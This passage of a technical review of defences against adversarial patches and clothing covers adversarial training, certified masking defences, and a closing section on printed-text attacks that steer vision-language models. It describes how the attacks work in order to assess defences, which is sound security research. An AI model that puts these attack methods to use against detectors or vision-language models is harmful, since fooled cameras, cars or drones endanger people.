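The physical test also changed the ranking of the defences. With the shared outfit, Jedi came first in the rendered test but fifth in the physical one. FNC fell from third to last, and IDBD rose from sixth to second. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Jedi's first place depended on the less realistic rendering. This is plausible because printing and camera blur can remove the fine variation that Jedi detects, and Jedi did better when the person was closer to the camera.

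However, part of the change may come from using different scores. AP includes low-confidence boxes, while the physical success rate ignores any box with a confidence of 0.5 or less. Separating the two effects would require calculating the same score for both sets of images. Until then, a developer choosing a defence for real cameras should give more weight to the physical ranking.

That ranking is uncertain because the test had only two wearers, both between 178 and 188 cm tall. The percentages are consistent with 128 frames per outfit, and frames from one video are far from independent trials, so small differences, such as 81.3% for UDF and 82.8% for LGS, mean very little. Zhang and colleagues also report no physical results for ordinary clothes, so the rates include any frames in which a defended detector would have missed the person anyway. Such misses can't explain much of the adversarially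 trained detector's 76.6%, because it rarely missed people wearing the outfit made for the undefended model.

The two detectors in the study, Faster R-CNN and FCOS, date from 2015 and 2019, and the physical rates in the table are only for Faster R-CNN. Newer detectors may give different results. The clothes are also conspicuous, so a guard might notice someone the detector misses. This hardly matters for an unattended camera, and conspicuous clothes can still show that a defence fails.

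## Adversarial training with patches and textures

A developer can train a vision model to withstand adversarial patches instead of removing suspected patches from images. Adversarial training does this by attacking the model throughout its training and correcting the errors that result. The finished model runs as fast as before and has no extra processing step that could hide its gradients.

### The two loops

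The usual measure of robustness takes the largest error that any alteration within a limit can cause and averages it over all images. Adversarial training looks for the model that makes this average as small as possible:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\right]$$

Here *θ* stands for the weights of the model *f*, the numbers that training adjusts. The training image is *x*, its correct label is *y*, the change to the image is *δ* and the size of the error is *L*. The condition under "max" means that no pixel may change by more than *ε*.

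The maximum is the inner loop, in which the program attacks the model without changing its weights. It calculates which way to shift each pixel to increase the error, takes a small step in that direction, trims any change larger than *ε*, and repeats these steps several times. The minimum is the outer loop, in which the program adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered images. It then attacks the updated model on the next batch.

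The program has to compute new attacks each time because a model that keeps seeing the same alterations can learn to recognise them and stay vulnerable to others. This slows training because, with seven attack steps per image, each adjustment of the weights takes about eight passes through the model instead of one.

A tester should attack the trained model with many more steps than training used, because a longer search may find alterations that still fool it.

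### Replacing the global limit with a mask

To train against patches, the program needs only one more ingredient, a mask *m*. This is a grid the size of the image, with 1 inside the patch and 0 everywhere else:

$$\tilde{x} = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\delta$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Inside the patch, *δ* replaces the image and may take any value, while the rest of the image stays the same. Suppose four neighbouring pixels all have a brightness of 200 out of 255. A global limit of 4 lets each vary from 196 to 204. A patch with the mask (0, 1, 1, 0) keeps the outer two at 200 and lets the middle two take any value from 0 to 255.

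The inner loop now has to set the patch's position as well as its colours, and methods differ mostly in how they do this.

### The first classifiers trained on patches

In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) first checked whether training on small changes across the whole image also protects a model against adversarial objects. They pasted adversarial eyeglass frames onto photos of ten people. Under a strong attack, the best model trained on whole-image changes recognised fewer than 40% of the faces. Even without an attack, it recognised fewer than 70%, compared with 99% for an ordinary model. On stop signs with adversarial stickers, the best accuracy among models trained this way was below 50%.

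The training had worked against the kind of attack it used. One of the face classifiers was still right 74% of the time when every pixel could change by up to 8/255. But this robustness did not carry over to attacks that make a large change in a small area.

Wu and colleagues trained classifiers on images containing adversarial rectangles. Their program slides a plain grey rectangle over the image to find the position where it causes the largest error, then optimises the pixels inside it to increase the error further. A faster version tests only the 10 or 30 positions with the largest gradients. The rectangles covered about 10% of a face image or 5% of a sign image. Accuracy on stop signs with adversarial stickers rose to over 90% with the full search and about 85% with the faster one. The face classifier also resisted adversarial eyeglass frames much better than before, although it had been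 trained only on rectangles.

All these attacks were digital. The stop sign test had only 40 images, so each one counts for 2.5 percentage points. Accuracy on ordinary traffic signs of all kinds fell from about 99% to 95%.

In *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020) let the patch move while its colours changed. After each step, they tried shifting the patch two pixels up, down, left and right, and kept the shift that increased the error most. Half of each training batch consisted of clean images. They tested classifiers on two sets of small images, CIFAR10 (animals and vehicles) and GTSRB (German traffic signs), with patches that covered 6.25% of the image but never its centre.

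The table gives error rates in per cent, so lower is better. The attacks in the last two columns also optimise the position.

| Training | CIFAR10, clean | GTSRB, clean | CIFAR10, attacked | GTSRB, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.7 | 2.7 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| Patches of random colours | 9.1 | 2.0 | 99.9 | 79.9 |
| Adversarial patches, one fixed position | 10.1 | 2.1 | 85.1 | 93.9 |
| Adversarial patches, random positions | 9.1 | 2.1 | 63.3 | 16.4 |
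| Adversarial patches, optimised positions | 8.8 | 2.7 | 45.1 | 10.6 |

Training with randomly coloured patches helped little, so exposure to partly covered images is not enough. Training with a patch in one fixed position gave the sign classifier almost no protection when the patch appeared elsewhere.

Stronger attacks produced much higher error rates. The last CIFAR10 model had an error rate of 24.4% when the attack used 50 steps and three starting points, but 45.1%, the figure in the table, when it used up to 1,000 steps and 33 starting points.

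Optimising the position also takes more computation, because each step needs five passes through the model instead of one. When Rao and colleagues gave every method the same number of passes, random positions with more steps on the colours did best on CIFAR10, with an error rate of 35.7%. On GTSRB, a position search that needs fewer passes because it tries only one random direction per step still did best, with an error rate of 10.4% against 20.0% for random positions.

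### How PBCAT trains a detector

An image given to a classifier usually contains one object, but a street photo may contain a dozen people, and a separate patch search for each person would multiply the computation. Li and colleagues designed patch-based composite adversarial training (PBCAT) to avoid this search.

They start with a detector whose backbone, the part that extracts visual features, has already gone through adversarial training as a classifier. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, had found such backbones essential, and had also found that earlier "robust" detectors gave a false sense of security. For each batch of photos, PBCAT then does the following:

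1. Give each labelled object a 50% chance of receiving a square patch, centred at a random point near the middle of its box.
2. Divide the patch into 8 by 8 smaller squares.
3. Calculate the gradient and keep the 32 squares where it is largest on average.
4. Change the pixels in those squares by up to 64/255, and every pixel in the photo by up to 4/255.
5. Use the same calculation to update both the attack and the detector's weights, and go through the batch eight times.

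Placing the patch at a random position keeps the detector from using it to locate the box. Half of the objects get no patch so that the detector also stays accurate on objects without one.

Using small squares removes the need to search for a position. Changing pixels with a large gradient would strongly affect the detector's error, so the program can find the sensitive areas of all objects in one calculation. The 32 squares that remain have the same total area as a standard AdvPatch, Thys and colleagues' patch for hiding people, but are scattered over the body. For a person whose box is 100 pixels wide and 240 high, the patch is 74 pixels across.

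The training includes a global change because clothing covers much more of a person than a patch does. Training on very large patches could also prepare a model for clothing, but such patches can destroy most of the information about the object. A global change of 4/255 affects every pixel and leaves the person recognisable.

Reusing gradients saves time because each pass both updates the attack and adjusts the weights. An ordinary inner loop makes several passes just to compute the attack, then another to adjust the weights. Eight steps of 8/255 are enough to take a pixel in the patch to its limit of 64/255. To offset the repeated passes, the program goes through the whole dataset only an eighth as many times.

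### What the training achieved

Li and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on COCO, a large collection of everyday photos, and tested how well it found people. They computed every attack with full knowledge of the detector under test, including its defence. They tested AdvPatch on photos from the Inria person dataset, and AdvTexture (a repeating fabric pattern) and AdvCaT (a camouflage pattern) on a rendered person. The table gives AP in per cent, where higher is better for the defender. AdvOD, the detector by Li, Chen and Hu, was trained only on small changes across the whole image and was the best earlier adversarially trained detector in the comparison.

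| Training of Faster R-CNN | Inria, no attack | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| AdvOD (global changes only) | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Square patches only | – | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Square patches and global changes | – | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

The PBCAT detector had roughly twice AdvOD's AP against AdvTexture, and its AP against AdvCaT was 17 points higher than AdvOD's. AP on the rendered person was 92.5% without an attack, so the textures still lowered the PBCAT detector's AP by more than 30 points.

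Training on square patches alone did not help, even against AdvPatch. This is surprising after the good results with classifiers, and Li and colleagues do not explain it. One possible reason is that their training limits the patch to changes of 64/255, whereas Rao and colleagues let the patch replace the pixels completely.

Training with square patches as well as global changes helped the detector against AdvPatch, but made it worse against both textures, AdvTexture and AdvCaT, than training with global changes alone. Small squares helped against both textures, but for AdvTexture the program had to select them by their gradients. Keeping a random half of the squares instead gave an AP of 47.0% against AdvCaT, still above AdvOD's 39.6%, but only 14.2% against AdvTexture.

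Larger training patches did not solve the problem either. In a version with 16 squares per patch, doubling the patch width lowered AP from 50.8% to 24.6% against AdvTexture and from 78.3% to 63.4% against AdvPatch. Li and colleagues suspect that the model's capacity is too limited and that such patches hide too much of the object.

The results are also sensitive to the share of squares kept. AP against AdvTexture was 60.2% when 50% of the squares were kept, but 19.0% with 70% and 43.7% with 30%. Li and colleagues compared these settings on the same attacks as in their main results. If they also used the comparison to choose the settings, the main results somewhat overstate the defense's robustness, and a new kind of texture would be a fairer test.

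The benefit also varies between detectors. FCOS finds objects in a single stage, and DN-DETR is a transformer.

| Detector | Training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | Ordinary | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| FCOS | AdvOD | 29.9 | 30.1 | 17.7 |
| FCOS | PBCAT | 58.0 | 55.1 | 26.0 |
| DN-DETR | Ordinary | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| DN-DETR | AdvOD | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| DN-DETR | PBCAT | 56.3 | 16.8 | 56.8 |

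With PBCAT, DN-DETR reached 56.8% against AdvCaT but only 16.8% against AdvTexture, so robustness to one clothing pattern is poor evidence of robustness to another. Li and colleagues emphasise that PBCAT improved FCOS's result against AdvPatch by 28 points over AdvOD. The gain over ordinary training was only 4 points, because AdvOD had made the detector worse. They also halved the limit on the patch's pixel changes for DN-DETR and FCOS, so the differences from Faster R-CNN may not be due to architecture alone.

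### Whether digital tests are enough

Li and colleagues argue that digital tests are sufficient. Physical attacks usually succeed less often than digital ones, so a detector that does well in digital tests should do even better against physical attacks.

Digital patches usually fool models more often than printed ones do, but in the APRICOT photos, small printed patches fooled Faster R-CNN about twice as often as small digital ones. Even when every attack is stronger in digital form, a digital test can rank defences wrongly, as it did with Jedi.

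Distance is a particular concern for adversarially trained detectors. In their trials of printed clothes, Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that attacks on most defences succeeded less often as the wearer moved away, but the adversarially trained detector was one of two exceptions. They think this is because such detectors are worse at finding small objects. PBCAT builds on the same training recipe, but Li and colleagues report no results by distance.

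The physical evidence in the PBCAT paper consists of four videos from the researchers who made AdvTexture and AdvCaT. The paper reports, without giving success rates, that the ordinary detector often missed the people in adversarial clothing and that the PBCAT detector found them in most frames.

Success rates from those videos would not have shown much anyway. The clothes are older than PBCAT, so nobody can have designed them to defeat it. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a detector trained only on small global changes, using 192 frames per pattern from the same researchers' videos. The detector's AP was 99% for AdvTexture and 100% for AdvCaT, compared with 0.2% and 5.9% for the undefended detector. Because this older method already scores at least 99%, the test can't show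 that PBCAT is better.

A proper physical test would use clothes computed against the PBCAT detector itself, since clothes made that way defeated the older kind of training.

### Clothing without design restrictions

AdvTexture has to repeat and AdvCaT has to look like camouflage, which makes both attacks weaker. The clothes in Zhang, Hu and colleagues' study had neither restriction, and in rendered tests they cut the AP of the older adversarially trained Faster R-CNN to 6.0%. Li and colleagues measured 30.5% and 39.6% for that kind of detector with the restricted textures.

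Li and colleagues did not test PBCAT against unrestricted clothing. Zhang, Hu and colleagues did not include it among their nine defences. Zhang, Chang and colleagues also left it out of their comparison, and they write that no unconstrained texture attack exists, although some of them had published one the year before. If unrestricted clothing lowered PBCAT's AP by as many points as it lowered the older detector's, PBCAT's AP would fall to between 20% and 40%. That is only a guess, but the experiment would be easy to run because the code for both the defence and the attack is public.

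Li and colleagues also did not test PBCAT on AdvTshirt, a patch that covers more of the body than AdvPatch. AdvTshirt lowered the AP of the older adversarially trained detector from 96% to 9.6%.

### Taking turns: higher-order patches

PBCAT updates its attack at every training step. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) updated the attack much less often, once per retraining. They computed a patch against an ordinary YOLOv10 detector, retrained the detector with that patch, computed a new patch against the retrained detector, and so on through five retrainings. They call the patches from later rounds higher-order patches.

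During retraining, each person had a 25% chance of carrying a patch. Bayer and colleagues warn that with too many patches, a detector may treat the patch as part of a person and detect people who are not there. They therefore also tested with patches at random positions in the image, which lowers the score of a detector that makes this mistake. REAP's adversarially trained DINO may have made a similar mistake with signs.

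They tried four versions of the exchange, with one or three new patches per round and training on either the newest patches only or all patches so far. For each round, they measured how much lower AP was with four patches that no detector had trained on than with plain grey ones. This AP is averaged over several IoU thresholds, so it is lower than the PBCAT figures and not comparable with them.

The detectors gained little when each round of training used one new patch and no older ones. Every retrained detector did better than the ordinary one against first-round patches, but patches from later rounds were more effective on average. Across all combinations of patch and detector, adversarial patches lowered AP by 0.10 on average and by up to 0.16, from about 0.52 with grey patches.

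With three new patches per round, the detectors did better against later patches but worse against earlier ones. The detector from round 2 did worse against first-round patches than the detector from round 1, and the same happened in each of the next three rounds. Training on all earlier patches stopped this forgetting, and three patches per round then worked better than one.

In all four versions, detectors from later rounds tended to be more robust on average. But retraining only partly restored the accuracy lost to new patches, and Bayer and colleagues leave open whether the exchange would converge. There is no general reason to expect convergence, because a detector that forgets old patches can go round in circles, like a rock-paper-scissors player who always answers the opponent's last move. In the versions that kept all the patches, AP fell unevenly as the patches became more advanced,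 so the attacks were still improving. Each patch took about 3.5 hours to compute, which limited the number of rounds.

The training also lacked variety. Even the most thorough version had used only 15 different patches by the fifth retraining, so the detector could have learned those patches rather than patches in general. Zheng and colleagues found that variety also matters for other patch defences, whose AP rose by about 15 points on average after training on a large and varied collection.

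Higher-order patches are useful for testing even without convergence. Bayer and colleagues tried them on 21 ordinary YOLO detectors, and second-round patches did clearly more damage than first-round ones in the versions that trained only on the newest patches. Testing only with patches computed against an undefended detector may therefore underestimate the danger even to other undefended detectors.

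### Costs, clean accuracy and unfamiliar attacks

PBCAT took 44 hours to train Faster R-CNN on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for AdvOD. It took about one and a half times as long as AdvOD to train FCOS and DN-DETR. Li and colleagues attribute the extra time mainly to selecting the squares, which their program does on the CPU rather than the graphics cards.

They left out the YOLO detectors, which need custom backbones that weren't available in adversarially trained form. Zhang, Chang and colleagues avoided this problem by giving YOLOv8 a standard backbone, but after training on small global changes its AP on clean Inria photos was only 66%, compared with 96% for Faster R-CNN. They report that YOLOv8's own backbone had a severe conflict between clean accuracy and robustness. A developer who needs a fast detector may therefore lose much more clean accuracy than the 0.8 points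 Faster R-CNN lost with PBCAT.

That 0.8 is a lenient measure because it applies to people in the Inria photos, whom the ordinary detector already finds almost perfectly. Li and colleagues also report no clean accuracy for the other 79 classes in the training data.

Training on patches alone seems to reduce accuracy less. Rao and colleagues' classifiers lost none, and Bayer and colleagues' YOLOv10 stayed at an AP of 0.58 to 0.59 in every round. Rao and colleagues suggest that patched pictures are so different from clean ones that learning to handle them does not affect how the classifiers handle the clean ones.

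*KDAT* (Yerushalmi Levi, Grolman and colleagues) reports that clean accuracy can rise. The method makes two copies of a detector and freezes one as a teacher. The teacher sees the clean photo, and the other copy, the student, learns to give the same answer when the photo contains a patch. Training on only 200 COCO images raised mAP under attack by 11 to 15 points. Clean mAP rose by 2 to 3 points in five of six comparisons and fell by about 2 in the other. On photos of printed patches among shop products, KDAT improved mAP by 22 points, but that dataset has only 30 attacked test images.

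KDAT uses ready-made patches and never recomputes them against the student, so it lacks the inner loop of adversarial training. An attacker who recomputes them needs only 8% to 10% more optimisation steps to fool the trained detector. The method takes little compute and protects against existing patches, but it offers almost no protection against an attacker who has the model.

PBCAT has better evidence of robustness to unfamiliar attacks, because AdvTexture and AdvCaT look nothing like its training patches and Li and colleagues computed both against the trained detector. PBCAT also raised AP from 31.7% to 90.9% against T-SEA, a patch designed to transfer between models, and from 54.4% to 86.3% against a natural-looking patch. Those two results are less informative, since Li and colleagues computed the patches on the undefended detector. They did not test a patch on an empty wall, so their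 results do not show whether PBCAT makes a detector report people who are not there.

Adversarial training can also make other defences work better. Adversarial spectrum defence (ASD), developed by Zhang, Chang and colleagues, separates an image into fine and coarse detail and blurs areas where the detail is unusually strong. An attacker can avoid the blur by using a low-contrast pattern, which lowered AP to 58.8% when ASD protected an ordinary Faster R-CNN. When ASD protected a detector adversarially trained to resist small changes, AP was 92.7% against the same pattern, and the strongest of three adaptive attacks lowered it only to 88.0%.

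With both defences, AP was 70.1% against AdvTexture and 54.6% against AdvCaT. PBCAT scored 10 points lower on AdvPatch and AdvTexture and 2 points higher on AdvCaT. The comparison is rough because each team designed the adaptive attacks on its own defence. ASD slows detection from 23 to 57 milliseconds per image. It needs no retraining, so a developer could put it in front of a detector trained with PBCAT, but neither team has tested that combination.

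## Certified defences against patches

Even a detector trained with PBCAT may fail against a pattern that nobody has computed yet. A certificate guarantees that, for one image, no patch up to a given size can change the defended model's correct answer, whatever the patch's position or content, even if the attacker knows the model and the defence completely.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate. It is a lower bound on accuracy under attack, whereas an attack test gives an upper bound. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) report both for one sign classifier in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*. Its certified accuracy was 60.0%, and it correctly classified 85.7% of images with patches they had computed. Its accuracy against the worst possible patches of that size is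 therefore between the two.

Chiang and colleagues proposed the first certified patch defence in the same paper as their attack that defeated LGS. The defence worked only for small models and small images. On CIFAR10, its certified accuracy was 30.8% with a patch covering 2.4% of the image. A year later, PatchCleanser reached 89.1%.

### How PatchCleanser works

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, start from the idea that a plain mask over the patch removes its effect. The defence doesn't know where the patch is, so it tries a set of masks that together cover every possible position. If the patch is *p* pixels wide and neighbouring masks start *s* pixels apart, each mask must have a width of at least

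$$m = p + s - 1$$

In a 224 by 224 pixel image, a 64 by 64 pixel mask moved in steps of 33 pixels needs six positions across and six down to cover every possible location of a 32 by 32 pixel patch (2% of the image). In each direction, the first position covers any patch that starts at pixels 0 to 32, the second covers starts from 33 to 65, and so on. This makes 36 masks, each hiding about 8% of the image.

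PatchCleanser then does the following:

1. Classify the image under each mask separately. If all 36 answers agree, return that answer.
2. Otherwise, take an answer that differs from the most common one. Keep its mask in place and add every other mask in turn.
3. If all the two-mask answers agree with it, return it. If not, discard it and try the next differing answer.
4. If none survives, return the most common answer.

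Suppose a patch makes a classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. The classifier predicts "speed limit" under 34 masks, "stop" under one that covers the patch, and "yield" under another. Adding a second mask to the "yield" image changes the prediction to "stop" when that mask covers the patch, so PatchCleanser discards "yield". Adding a second mask to the "stop" image never changes the prediction, because the first mask already covers the patch, so PatchCleanser returns "stop".

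To certify an image, the developer takes the clean version and checks that the classifier is right under every single mask and every pair. If so, PatchCleanser can't return a wrong answer for any patched version:

- At least one mask covers the patch, and the classifier is right under that mask. If all 36 answers agree, they must therefore agree on the correct one.
- A wrong answer in the minority can't survive the second round, because one of the second masks covers the patch and brings back the correct answer.
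- A wrong majority can't win by default. The correct answer would then be in the minority, and it would survive the second round because its mask has already removed the patch.

The check needs 36 single-mask predictions and 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 two-mask predictions, 666 in total. This much computation is needed mostly in testing. In use, the 36 single-mask predictions usually agree on an ordinary image, and PatchCleanser stops without making the two-mask predictions.

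The check also needs the correct label, so developers can run it only on labelled test images. Certified accuracy estimates how robust the model will be in use, but it does not guarantee the answer for any new image.

On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, PatchCleanser with a vision transformer had a clean accuracy of 83.9% and a certified accuracy of 62.1% against one square patch covering 2% of the image. The same transformer without the defence had a clean accuracy of 84.8%. On ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, certified accuracy was 96.4%.

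### Faster certificates

PatchGuard, an earlier defence, limits how far a patch's influence can spread inside the model. It uses a network with small receptive fields, which means that each internal feature depends on only a small area of the image. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PatchCURE*, give the largest number of features, in each direction, that a patch can affect:

$$\left\lceil \frac{p + r - 1}{s} \right\rceil$$

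A patch *p* pixels wide can affect at most ⌈(*p* + *r* − 1)/*s*⌉ features in each direction, where *r* is the width of a receptive field, *s* is the distance between neighbouring fields, and the brackets mean rounding up. With a 32-pixel patch and fields 17 pixels wide and 8 pixels apart, the patch can affect at most 6 by 6 features in a grid of about 26 by 26. PatchGuard combines the features so that a few corrupted ones have limited influence. The model needs to run only once, but it classifies less accurately because each feature covers only a small part of the image.

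Smoothed vision transformers classify many small parts of the image separately and take a vote. For example, the parts might be 224 vertical strips, each 19 pixels wide, with one starting at every column and wrapping around at the edge. A patch 32 pixels wide touches 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 strips. At worst, it switches 50 votes from the winning class to the runner-up, so it cannot overturn a lead of more than 100 votes.

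PatchCURE combines small receptive fields with PatchCleanser's masks. It splits a classifier into two parts and runs the first part, which has small receptive fields, only once. It then masks the features instead of the pixels and reruns only the second part for each mask. Moving the split later reduces the computation repeated for each mask. The table gives results on ImageNet for one 2% patch, measured on a single workstation graphics card.

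| Defence | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (vision transformer) | 83.7 | 0 | 191.7 |
| PatchGuard | 54.6 | 26.0 | 177.4 |
| Smoothed vision transformer, most robust version | 73.2 | 38.2 | 0.8 |
| PatchCleanser, most robust version | 82.5 | 61.1 | 2.1 |
| PatchCleanser, faster version | 82.0 | 55.1 | 12.5 |
| PatchCURE, intermediate version | 80.0 | 46.7 | 58.4 |
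| PatchCURE, fastest version | 78.3 | 44.2 | 189.9 |

PatchCleanser's figures here are slightly lower than those in its own paper, which used extra training data. It processes two images per second, which is far too slow for a car's camera. The fastest version of PatchCURE is about as fast as the undefended model, so computing time is no longer a general objection to certified defences. However, this version loses 17 points of certified accuracy, and its robustness also falls fastest as patches grow.

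### Results from 2025 and 2026

The highest recent figure comes from *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which reports 84.5% clean accuracy and 75.5% certified accuracy for a 2% patch on ImageNet, with only one round of masks. The masks overlap so that exactly six cover any patch. If the predictions on the masked images disagree and one class has exactly six votes, CertMask returns that class. Otherwise, it returns the most common class.

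The proofs show that the masks cover every patch, but not that this voting rule always gives the correct answer. Suppose a patch fools the classifier under all but one of the masks that leave it visible. The correct class then has seven votes instead of six, and CertMask may return the wrong majority class. CertMask's 75.5% is therefore not a guarantee in the same sense as PatchCleanser's 62.1%.

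CertMask may not be faster either. Lyu and colleagues emphasise that its computation grows in proportion to the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's can grow with the square. But their formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks for this setting, while PatchCleanser usually makes 36 predictions and at most 666. They report no running times.

Better training improves PatchCleanser without changing its proof. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) trains the classifier on images with especially harmful masks. Lyu and colleagues report that this gives 82.4% clean accuracy and 64.9% certified accuracy for a patch covering 2% of the image. This may still be the best ImageNet result with a complete proof.

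Training matters even more for traffic signs, where one mask can hide the digits of a speed limit. With normally trained classifiers, Saxena and colleagues could certify only 1.7% to 4.8% of German sign images, and none of the 651 speed limit signs in the test they break down by sign type. They then trained the classifiers on images covered by pairs of PatchCleanser's masks, often placed near the centre. These classifiers achieved the 60.0% reported above, for a patch covering 2.4% of the image, while clean accuracy with the defence fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gain, because PatchCleanser's developers had also trained their classifiers with parts of the images hidden.

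Other recent work uses certified detection, which guarantees only that the system will warn when a patch has caused a wrong answer. This is easier to prove, but an attacker can force constant warnings. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduces HiCert, which also warns when the classifier has low confidence under any mask. HiCert reduced the gap between clean and certified accuracy on ImageNet from 9.1 points to 0.1 for a 2% patch. A system that warned about every picture could certify all of them, so a buyer should ask how often it warns about ordinary ones.

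In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) address the problem that a deployed system doesn't know whether its picture already contains a patch. Without the correct label, it can still check whether the classifier gives the same answer under every pair of masks as it does with no mask. They prove that at least one of the masked answers will differ if a patch has changed the unmasked answer on an image that was certifiable when clean. Their defence uses up to four masks at once. It certified 24.8% of ImageNet pictures in which a 32-pixel patch had fooled the classifier, while PatchCURE certified none. But on clean pictures its certified accuracy was 39.5%, compared with 53.4% for PatchCURE. Certifying the 50,000 validation images took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds each.

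### Masks for object detectors

A small mask may not protect an object detector if the patch is larger than expected. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) therefore masks everything on one side of a line. It uses 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines and masks each side of each line in turn, then runs the detector on the resulting 120 images. Whatever the patch's size or shape, any line that misses it has one side with no patch, where the detector may still find the object.

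ObjectSeeker adds these boxes to those from the full image and removes duplicates. It drops a box from a masked image only if more than 60% of that box lies inside a full-image box of the same class. An attacker who adds false boxes to confuse this step therefore can't remove every trace of the object. If a box *b* comes from an image without the patch and *g* is the object's true box, the final output includes a box that covers more than this share of *g*:

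$$\frac{0.6\,|b| - |b \setminus g|}{|g|}$$

The bars mean area, and *b* \ *g* is the part of *b* outside the object. If *b* covers half of a person and nothing else, the guaranteed share is 30%.

In ObjectSeeker's main tests, an object counts as certified if a box of the right class is guaranteed to overlap it at all, so the overlap may be tiny and the box far too large. Such a box may be enough to make a car brake, but not to measure the distance to a pedestrian. The certificate also covers only attacks that hide objects, because ObjectSeeker keeps any false detections that the patch causes in the full image.

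Xiang and colleagues measured ObjectSeeker's certified recall, the share of real objects with a certificate, for one patch covering 1% of the image. They set the detector to find 80% of objects in VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, when there was no attack (its clean recall). Certified recall was 68.0% for patches far from the object, 55.2% for patches close to it and 22.5% for patches that could lie on it. On the harder COCO photographs, with a clean recall of 60%, certified recall for patches that could lie on the object was 11.7%. Average precision on clean images fell by about one point. With eight graphics cards and other optimisations, ObjectSeeker can process 25 VOC images per second.

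### Larger patches, several patches and clothing

Certified accuracy falls as patches grow. On ImageNet, PatchCleanser's was 46.1% for a patch covering 8% of the image and 20.5% for one covering 25%. Many real stickers are larger than the 2% of the image usually tested. In Hingun and colleagues' road sign benchmark, the smallest patch covered about 9% of a stop sign. A patch's share of the image also grows as the camera gets closer, so a sticker that fills 2% of a frame at 10 m fills 8% at 5 m.

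PatchCleanser's developer must also choose a maximum patch size in advance, and the proof no longer holds if the real patch is larger. Overestimating the size is safer and hardly affects clean accuracy, but it lowers certified accuracy. Certified accuracy on 500 ImageNet pictures also fell, from 68.2% to 49.8%, when Xiang and colleagues allowed any rectangle covering up to 1% of the image instead of only a square.

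Eykholt and colleagues put several stickers on their stop sign, but most certificates assume a single patch. PatchCleanser can handle two patches by using two masks wherever it would normally use one. Certification then requires the correct answer under every combination of up to four masks. With 36 mask positions, this takes 66,711 predictions, compared with 666 for one patch. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy was 45.8% for two patches each covering 1% of the image, compared with 63.2% for one patch covering 2%. Zhou and colleagues found that neither PatchCURE nor a recent voting defence could certify any image against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels, which together cover about 9% of the image.

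One way to certify against larger patches is to weaken the guarantee. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) certifies only that the correct class stays among a classifier's top few answers. With a patch 96 pixels wide, it certified 29.9% to 57.3% of images, depending on the setting. This guarantee could help a system that passes several candidates to a person, but it is less useful for a self-driving car, which has to act on one answer.

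A full-body garment is a problem even when it fills little of the picture. A distant person's clothes may fit under one of PatchCleanser's masks, but the mask would then hide the person too, so the classifier couldn't recognise them and the certificate would fail. ObjectSeeker has the same difficulty, because any part of the image without the garment contains at most the person's head, hands and feet. Its developers exclude patches that cover the whole object. Developers of vision systems therefore still have to rely on training and adaptive tests against adversarial clothing, which don't prove that a system is robust.

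## Tests of vision-language models and robot controllers

Classifiers and detectors choose from a fixed list of classes. A vision-language model takes a picture with a question or instruction and answers in sentences, so a drone or car can use its answers as commands. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup on the plate", directly into movements of a robot arm. Printed patterns can mislead these models much as they mislead detectors, and so can printed words if the model can read.

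### Words that override the picture

CLIP, a model from 2021, matches pictures with captions. It turns both into lists of numbers, and training on 400 million captioned images made the lists similar when a picture and a caption belong together. To classify an object, a program compares its photo with captions such as "a photo of a cup" and picks the closest. In 2021, Goh and colleagues found that a handwritten label on an object could make CLIP answer with the word on the label. People can read the label too but still recognize the object, so the labelled object is an adversarial example that can be made without computation.

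*Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) summarises SCAM, a later test that used handwritten notes on 99 models. Accuracy fell by 26 percentage points on average, but the drop ranged from 3 to 66 points, so a result for one model is weak evidence about another.

*SceneTAP* (Cao, Xing and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack meant to add text that fits the scene in a photo, since a stray note looks out of place. GPT-4o chose a wrong answer to a question about the photo and a plausible surface to write it on, and an image generator painted the answer there. The average attack success rate was 33.8% when GPT-4o itself answered questions about the altered photos, compared with 15.8% for the original photos. For three older open models, it was 56.6%, compared with 26.0%.

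On questions about driving scenes, GPT-4o's rate was 73.4% with the added words and 47.1% on the original photos. The original photos had no added words to follow, so the mistakes on them were ordinary ones, and the attack added about 26 points. On object recognition, the rate rose only from 0.2% to 7.8%. Cao and colleagues also printed some of the words and photographed them in real places, but they present four examples and no success rate.

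### Signs shown to a drone and a robot car

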